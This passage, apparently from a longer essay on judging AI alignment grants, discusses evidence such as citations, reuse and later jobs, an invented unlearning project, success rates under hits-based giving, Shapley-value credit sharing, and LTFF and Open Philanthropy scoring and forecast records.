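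The NIH numbers apply less well to alignment research. NIH reviewers had to predict how a project would go, but people judging a result can read the proof or run the code, so they should agree more often about whether it works. Citations are probably a worse guide in alignment than in medicine, because much of the work appears in forum posts.

Small funds also can't afford many reviewers for each result. If twelve reviewers each spent four hours on a result at $100 an hour, the bill would be $4,800, or 16% of a $30,000 grant. And the formula assumes that reviewers judge independently, but twelve people who went to the same workshops and read the same forum may share the same mistakes, which averaging their opinions won't remove.

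### Use, money and jobs

Use by other researchers is better evidence than a citation because it takes them time. An evaluator can find some of this use by reading the citing papers, counting downloads and looking for software built on the original, but has to ask around for the rest, partly because companies often don't disclose the methods they have tried. Work that is quick and easy to use has an advantage whether or not it is sound, since a benchmark that runs in ten minutes will attract more users than one that takes a week. Researchers can also adopt a method because it is popular. Hundreds took up sparse autoencoders before anyone had shown that the technique beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

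Further funding shows that a funder was still interested, and it is easy to look up in public databases. A lack of further funding reveals very little, as with LTFF renewals. A second grant may also reflect the same opinions as the first, if the second funder consults the first one's referees. When money is plentiful, as it was around the start of 2022, weak projects get renewals too.

A grantee's later job shows what an employer thought of the person, and an evaluator can usually find it on a personal website or professional profile. It may be the best evidence about a grant that paid for training, but it is weak evidence about a theorem. An AI company might hire a grantee for being a good programmer and never read the research. Some of these jobs may not help alignment, since the new employee could end up making models more powerful. Researchers who stay independent get no credit on this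 measure, so Wentworth would look like a failure.

### Why alignment results are harder to judge

The most basic problem in judging a result is that the systems it is meant for may not exist yet. Kosoy's guarantees are for agents that nobody has built. Experiments on current models avoid this problem, but a method that works on all of them can still fail on a system too capable for people to supervise. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described the AI companies' plan as relying on training on human feedback for as long as it worked, knowing that it would eventually stop working, and then using AI systems to help with the supervision. A good experimental result on such a method is evidence mainly about how well it works before that point. The launch post for LessWrong's review acknowledges that it isn't clear how much machine-learning experiments reveal about whether and how AI might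 kill everyone.

A result may also speed up AI capabilities. Zhang worried that better ways to steer language models could do this. An evaluator who thinks faster progress is dangerous should count this against the result, but none of the usual measures reflect it. If a company uses an alignment method to make a more attractive product, the paper gains citations, the method gains users, and the author may get a job offer.

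Negative results cause the opposite problem. A short account of a failure, such as the imagined tool that never worked, can save other people months, but researchers seldom write one because it takes time and makes a poor start to the next grant application. It would probably also get few citations, because people who drop a plan after reading it don't write a paper that could cite it.

Finally, experts disagree about which problems matter. *Review AI Alignment posts* calls the field "preparadigmatic", meaning it doesn't yet have shared problems and methods, which makes common standards of quality hard to set. In the comments on that post, the researcher with mixed feelings said that people often accept a work's technical claims but dispute whether it makes any progress on alignment. He thought work might be uncontroversial only within a single school of thought. He had spent about six months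 in total debating such disagreements. Another participant thought long published debates had changed many readers' minds but not the debaters' own.

It therefore makes sense to ask experts separately whether a result is correct and whether it matters. The 2023 review of natural abstractions contains both kinds of judgment, with careful proofs of Wentworth's theorems followed by doubts about how much they would help. One competent stranger may be enough to check correctness. To judge importance, an evaluator should ask several people who disagree with each other about alignment and report their answers separately, because averaging "essential" and "pointless" would produce a view that none of them holds.

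### An invented project at one year and at five

A hypothetical researcher gets $35,000 for six months to develop a way of removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to make poisons, from a language model. She publishes the method and 400 questions that test whether the knowledge is really gone. All the figures below are made up, and the dates count from the end of the grant.

| Measure | After one year | After five years |
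|---|---|---|
| Publication and citations | Accepted at a leading conference, 20 citations | 310 citations, a third of them in papers about why the method fails |
| Forum votes | 160 points | 168 points |
| Annual review | 30th among the year's posts | Still 30th, as nobody votes again |
| Expert opinion | Two of three experts impressed | All three think the method failed, and two consider the questions important |
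| Use by others | Three groups try the method | Forty groups use the questions, and a company uses the method to make a chatbot cheaper to run |
| Further funding | $80,000 for another year | Nothing after the second year |
| Later employment | None, still living on grants | Leads a safety team of six |

After one year, the project looks excellent on every measure except employment. In the second year, another team shows that the method only hides the knowledge, and that a few dozen training examples bring it back. An evaluator in the third year reasonably records the project as a failure, because the method has been refuted, there is no new funding, and hardly anybody uses the test yet.

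By year five, the judgment of the grant depends on which result is considered. The method never did what she had promised the fund, and it helped a company build a cheaper product, which some donors would count against her. However, her questions have exposed the same flaw in a dozen later methods before anyone relied on those methods. She wrote the questions in the last two weeks of the grant to check her own work, and her application hadn't mentioned them.

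## How a whole portfolio of grants is judged

Whether the invented researcher's $35,000 was well spent depends on the year and on which of her results one counts. A donor to a fund pays for hundreds of such grants at once and would like a single number to judge them by. The most obvious one, the success rate (the share of grants that worked), is a poor measure of how much good the money did when a fund expects most of its grants to fail.

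### Why the success rate misleads

According to *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Holden Karnofsky dedicated Open Philanthropy to "hits-based giving", in which 90% of grants achieve nothing and the rest achieve enough to justify the whole. Karnofsky's own claim was slightly weaker, that he was open to work more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. He considered a grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

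He gave impressive historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people think started the Green Revolution and saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. But histories of philanthropy seldom mention donors who backed similar long shots and got nothing, so a funder can't use these examples to estimate how often such bets succeed.

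Karnofsky also argued that a hits-based funder shouldn't insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a full public justification, because the best ideas often lack all of these at first. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with few ways to spot bad judgment in advance, so what they can find out afterwards matters more.

The argument for hits-based giving depends on value being heavy-tailed, which means that a few items hold most of the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses two formulas for the value of 500 projects ranked from best to worst. In the first, the project in place k is worth 0.99^k, so each is worth 1% less than the one before. In the second it is worth 2/k², so the second project is worth a quarter of the first and the tenth only a hundredth. The shares of total value are very different:

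| | Value 0.99^k | Value 2/k² |
|---|---|---|
| Best project | 1% | 61% |
| Best ten projects | 10% | 94% |

Nobody has measured which formula is closer to the truth for alignment grants. Citations of medical research are very unequal, which suggests something like the second formula. Manifund assumes the second formula when it estimates that its early support for Timaeus is worth more than all the money it has regranted.

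Suppose two hypothetical funds each make 20 grants of the same size. The steady fund has 12 successes worth 1 each. The long-shot fund has three successes, two worth 1 and one worth 100.

| | Steady fund | Long-shot fund |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 15% |
| Total value | 12 | 102 |
| Total value without the best grant | 11 | 2 |

The long-shot fund did 8.5 times as much good with a quarter of the success rate. It may also have been lucky. Suppose each of its grants had a 2% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth 1. The expected value of the 20 grants is then

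20 × (0.02 × 100 + 0.10 × 1) = 42

which is still far better than 12. But the chance of getting at least one great success in 20 tries is only 33%. Two times out of three, the fund would have about two small successes to show for its money, and so would a fund whose managers were simply bad at choosing.

### Disappointing, too safe or about right?

In 2021, Sempere reported a success rate of 30 to 40%, which disappointed him. One commenter took the even balance of good and bad surprises as a sign that the managers had predicted well. Another thought the results skewed so positive that the fund must be taking too little risk.

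A success rate of 30 to 40% is disappointing only if one assumes that successes are worth roughly the same and that a good fund would have had more of them. Funders who practice hits-based giving reject the first assumption. Checking the second would require the success rate of a comparable fund, measured the same way, and nobody had one. Sempere himself added that the rate might suggest the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

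The argument that the fund was too cautious assumes that riskier projects were available and worth more on average. Sempere pictured a bag of "golden tickets", "sure things" and "duds". If a sure thing is worth 1 and a long shot has a 2% chance of being a golden ticket worth 100, the long shot is worth 2 on average, and a fund with many successes has probably funded too many sure things. If a golden ticket is worth only 30, the long shot is worth 0.6 on average, and a fund with the same success rate was right to be cautious.

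Sempere also doubted that real projects were so sharply divided. Someone who does valuable research usually has some smaller successes along the way, so Sempere would think less of a research group that failed repeatedly.

The strongest version of the worry that managers are too cautious came later in the discussion. If managers prefer applications that look typical or safe, they may be choosing only from the ordinary part of a heavy-tailed range and missing the outliers. That could well be true of a fund that relies on references, but the evidence would be in the applications it rejected. The person who made this argument decided that their first intuition had probably "misfired", because the share of grants that beat expectations had no straightforward implication either way.

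An even balance of results above and below expectations doesn't establish that the managers were well calibrated, because a heavy-tailed grant's expected value is much higher than its typical result. If a grant has a 2% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless, its expected value is 2, but 98 times out of 100 it produces nothing. A hits-based fund that predicted well should therefore see most of its grants fall short of their expected value. The even balance suggests that Sempere compared each grant with its typical result, which is natural when reading a short write-up, but that comparison doesn't show whether the managers were right about the rare large results. They could also have predicted accurately while choosing projects of little value.

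All three readers used categories that ignore how much value a grant produced. A commenter imagined one grant holding 99% of the value, which would happen if 22 of the 23 rated grants were worth 1 each and the other was worth 2,178. That grant could still have fallen short of hopes if the grantee had hoped to solve a huge problem and solved a third of it. One commenter wanted an extra category for grants that did extremely well, and thought the note-taking software Roam might belong there. That category would have been a clear improvement, though it would probably be empty in most years.

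### How little 23 grants can show

Suppose that one grant in 50 is a great success. The chance that a review of 23 grants finds none is

0.98^23 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. An evaluator who finds none has therefore learned little. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate could still be anything up to about 12%, or one grant in eight. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one great success, the evaluator would have to review 149 grants.

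Comparing funds is harder still. Suppose 1 in 50 of one fund's grants is a great success, compared with 1 in 25 of another's, and 23 grants from each are reviewed. The better fund will show more great successes only 46% of the time. The two will tie 37% of the time, usually with none each, and the worse fund will show more 18% of the time.

The Long-Term Future Fund's 820 or so grants are a much better sample. If 1 in 50 grants is a great success, the fund should have made about 16 of them, and chance alone would rarely take the number outside 9 to 24. A retrospective of all the grants could therefore distinguish a rate of 1 in 50 from 1 in 20. It would still provide little evidence about the very largest successes. If only 1 grant in 500 is that successful, there is a 19% chance that the fund made none.

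*How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question in its title. That would pay for a few days of work, but judging by the arithmetic, the study would need to cover hundreds of grants.

### Dividing credit between two funders

Even if an evaluator finds a great success, the fund may not deserve all the credit. Counterfactual impact, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the grant, works well for a single funder but badly for several. If two funders were both necessary, each can claim the whole result, as the LTFF and Miles's Patreon supporters could for his videos. If either would have paid for everything, neither gets any credit by this measure.

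The Shapley value, which Sempere prefers, avoids both problems. To calculate it, imagine that the people behind a project join one at a time, and credit each with whatever value they add on arrival. Do this for every possible order and take the average:

Shapley value of a person = average over all orders of [value with that person and everyone before them − value with only those before them]

People in the same position get the same share, nobody gains by arriving early or late, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing.

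Suppose a researcher needs $40,000 to produce a result worth 12, and two funders, A and B, could each pay the full sum. The result becomes possible as soon as the researcher and one funder are both there:

| Order of arrival | Who makes the result possible |
|---|---|
| Researcher, A, B | A |
| Researcher, B, A | B |
| A, researcher, B | Researcher |
| A, B, researcher | Researcher |
| B, researcher, A | Researcher |
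| B, A, researcher | Researcher |

The researcher and the two funders could join the project in six different orders. The researcher's arrival makes the project possible in four of them, so the researcher gets 8 units of credit. Each funder's arrival does so in one order, so each funder gets 2. By the counterfactual measure, the researcher would get 12 and both funders nothing. Sempere finds the same split of two thirds, one sixth and one sixth for an organization with one job and two equally good applicants.

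If each funder has only $20,000, all three people are necessary. Whoever arrives last makes the result possible, so each gets a credit of 4. Each also has a counterfactual impact of 12, so their impacts add up to 36, although the result is worth only 12.

Kosoy's second grant is a real example, since the LTFF and MIRI each paid half of her stipend. The LTFF's share of the credit depends on whether MIRI would otherwise have paid the whole stipend, which outsiders don't know.

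The Shapley value has its own weakness, because the result depends on who is counted as a participant. Sempere gives an example where a government spends $60 million on vaccinations and a small charity spends $100,000 on reminders that persuade another 500,000 people to come. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 people, at 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 people for the same reminders, at $2.20 each. An evaluator of a research grant would have to decide whether to count the supervisor, the university and the people who wrote the free software.

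### Work that would have happened anyway

The LTFF sometimes paid for research that another funder would have supported. The value of its grant then depends on what the other funder did with the money it saved.

Suppose again that the research is worth 12, and leave out the researcher for simplicity. If the LTFF hadn't paid for it, another fund would have, and the total value would have been 12. Because the LTFF did pay, the other fund spent its money on a project worth 6, bringing the total to 18. The LTFF's counterfactual impact is therefore 6, half of what it seems to have achieved. Its Shapley value is 9, the average of the 12 it would add by arriving first and the 6 it would add by arriving second. If the other fund couldn't find anything else worth doing, the LTFF's counterfactual impact would fall to zero and its Shapley value to 6.

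Other donors occasionally stepped in, as with the two April 2019 grants that CEA didn't pay. But they may have relied on the fund's recommendation, in which case the managers' judgment made a difference even though the fund's money wasn't needed.

Discoveries can overlap in the same way. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus around the same time, so neither had any counterfactual impact, which seems absurd. Sempere gives each of them half the credit. The two teams that published on sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other in 2023 are a smaller example. Suppose, for illustration, that their common result was worth 10 and that each team also had evidence worth 2 that the other lacked. Each team then has a counterfactual impact of 2 and a Shapley value of 7, and the two Shapley values add up to the total value of 14.

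The same reasoning applies to harm. If ten people each release a dangerous AI model that any of the others would have released, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value divides the damage among them. A fund that worries about speeding up AI capabilities probably shouldn't excuse a grant because someone else would have published the same technique.

The Shapley value can be a bad guide for deciding what to fund next. One critic imagined a donor with $5,000 and two options. The first saves three lives, but another donor is 99.9% certain to pay for it anyway. The second saves one life, and nobody else will pay for it. The first option looks better under a simple Shapley calculation, which credits the donor with 1.5 lives for the first and 1 for the second. But if the donor funds the second, four people live instead of three.

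Donors who look only at counterfactual impact can also go wrong. In Sempere's example, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or do separate projects worth 10 each. Each person would have a counterfactual impact of 100 in the joint project, so they all join it and produce a total of 100 instead of 200.

Another commenter proposed a sensible compromise, which is to treat other people's firm decisions as fixed and divide credit only among those who are still choosing. A funder looking at a new application should mostly ask what will happen if it says no. The Shapley value is more useful for judging past grants, because it stops two funds from each claiming full credit for the same success.

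Funders can also avoid some of the problem by sharing costs. The Long-Term Future Fund explains that on Lightcone Commons, funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. This removes the temptation to wait until someone else pays first.

### What the fund estimated beforehand

To judge whether managers chose well, an evaluator needs to know what they expected, but the LTFF rarely recorded those expectations as numbers. In 2023 one manager guessed that colleagues made rough numerical estimates for 5 to 20% of grants. Another had estimated the value of whole classes of grants, such as stipends for independent researchers, and applied rough rules to individual cases.

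A third manager compared each application with a grant that was only just worth making. If an application cost three times as much as that grant, the manager asked whether funding it would be better than making three grants of that kind. This is a good way to decide quickly, but it produces only a yes or no, which leaves nothing to check later.

Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored grant applications from −5 to +5. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) explains that a grant needed an average score above a threshold, which had been between 2.0 and 2.5 and had recently risen to 2.9. The fund approved 263 of 878 applications in the year to March 2023. Managers mostly scored how likely a grant was to pass the threshold, and they took less care over applications that were clearly above or below it. They didn't necessarily expect a grant with a score of 4 to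 do twice as much good as a grant with a score of 2.

The same post describes fictional grants the fund would make at different budgets. With only $100,000 for six months, it might pay $55,000 for a highly recommended computer scientist to study how advanced models fail. With $7.5 million, it might also pay $85,000 for someone to move into the theory of agents after an earlier grant had produced no substantial results. With $10 million, it might send a student to present a paper that the managers didn't find very impressive. These examples show donors what an extra dollar would probably buy, which is more useful than a list of the fund's best grants. But the managers blended details from several applications to protect applicants' privacy, so nobody can look up how the projects went.

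Someone with access to the fund's real scores and progress reports could cheaply test whether the scores predict results. When the fund raised its threshold at the end of 2022, it calculated that the new one would have excluded 28% of its grants from earlier that year. It had already paid for those grants, so their results could be compared with those of the other 72%. Donors would have a reason to trust the fund's ranking if the lower-scoring grants did much worse, but if they did just as well, scoring above the new threshold meant very little.

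### Predictions, rejected applicants and lotteries

Open Philanthropy has gone further than the LTFF in recording what it expected from its grants. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions with a probability and a deadline, for example a 75% chance that a trusted expert will call the grantee's work "very good" after two years. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates this practice to early 2016.

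*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that by March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. A 70% prediction scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it comes true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The average was 0.217, while always saying 50% would score 0.25.

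That is a modest improvement, although the probabilities were mostly well calibrated, so things given a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. The main exception was the eight predictions above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time. The bigger weakness was that staff seldom gave probabilities far from 50% in the right direction. Prieto passes on a possible explanation from Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the foundation's internal forecasting guide: staff spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions.

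The exercise has some gaps. The same person usually made and scored a prediction, and staff had judged only 743 of the 1,345 predictions ready for scoring as true or false. Many of the examples concern hiring or milestones, which are easy to check but don't measure the value of the work. Unlikely predictions matter most to a hits-based funder. Those in the lowest group were given an average probability of 6%, but 12% came true. If that held for great successes as well, the foundation would be underrating its long shots, but none of Prieto's examples are about whether a grant would be worth a hundred others.

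A fair evaluation also needs a date fixed in advance. The invented researcher's grant looked excellent after one year and bad after three, so an evaluator who chose the date afterwards could reach either conclusion. Astral Codex Ten asks grantees for updates at set times. For the one-year reports in its *ACX Grants Project Updates*, grantees also rated their own progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. Self-ratings are probably generous, but all the grantees answer the same question at the same time. EA Funds plans quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund that include an assessment of impact. Three months is long enough to see whether a grantee has started work, but usually too short to see anything else.

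None of this shows what the money changed, which would require looking at people who applied and didn't get it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested asking rejected applicants whether they had made progress anyway, which would also show how often the programme turned down good projects. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had a list of several hundred rejected applicants from a single year. In late 2023 it described some of the most promising applications it had recently rejected, including one for $25,000 for research on a language model that plays chess, but it didn't publicly follow up on them. Apparently no other funder of individual alignment researchers has followed up on its rejected applicants in public either.

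Comparing grantees with rejected applicants would make the fund's grants look more effective than they were, because the fund presumably rejected the weaker applicants. Choosing at random among borderline applications would solve this. In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published fictionalized versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of a doctorate. If managers can hardly tell such applications apart, they would lose very little by drawing lots, and any later difference between the winners and losers would be due to the grants or to chance. Science funders such as the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand already use lotteries for some grants, but the LTFF doesn't seem to have tried one.

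Suppose 60 borderline applicants enter the draw each year and 30 win, and two years later 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers are doing alignment research. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-percentage-point difference is about 25 points, so one year of draws would not be enough to show an effect. The fund would need about 95 people in each group, or a little over three years of draws, for a good chance of detecting it. Even then, it would learn only how much a typical borderline grant affects someone's career. If 1 in 50 winners has a great success, the fund should expect about two among 95 winners, too few to tell whether the grants caused them.
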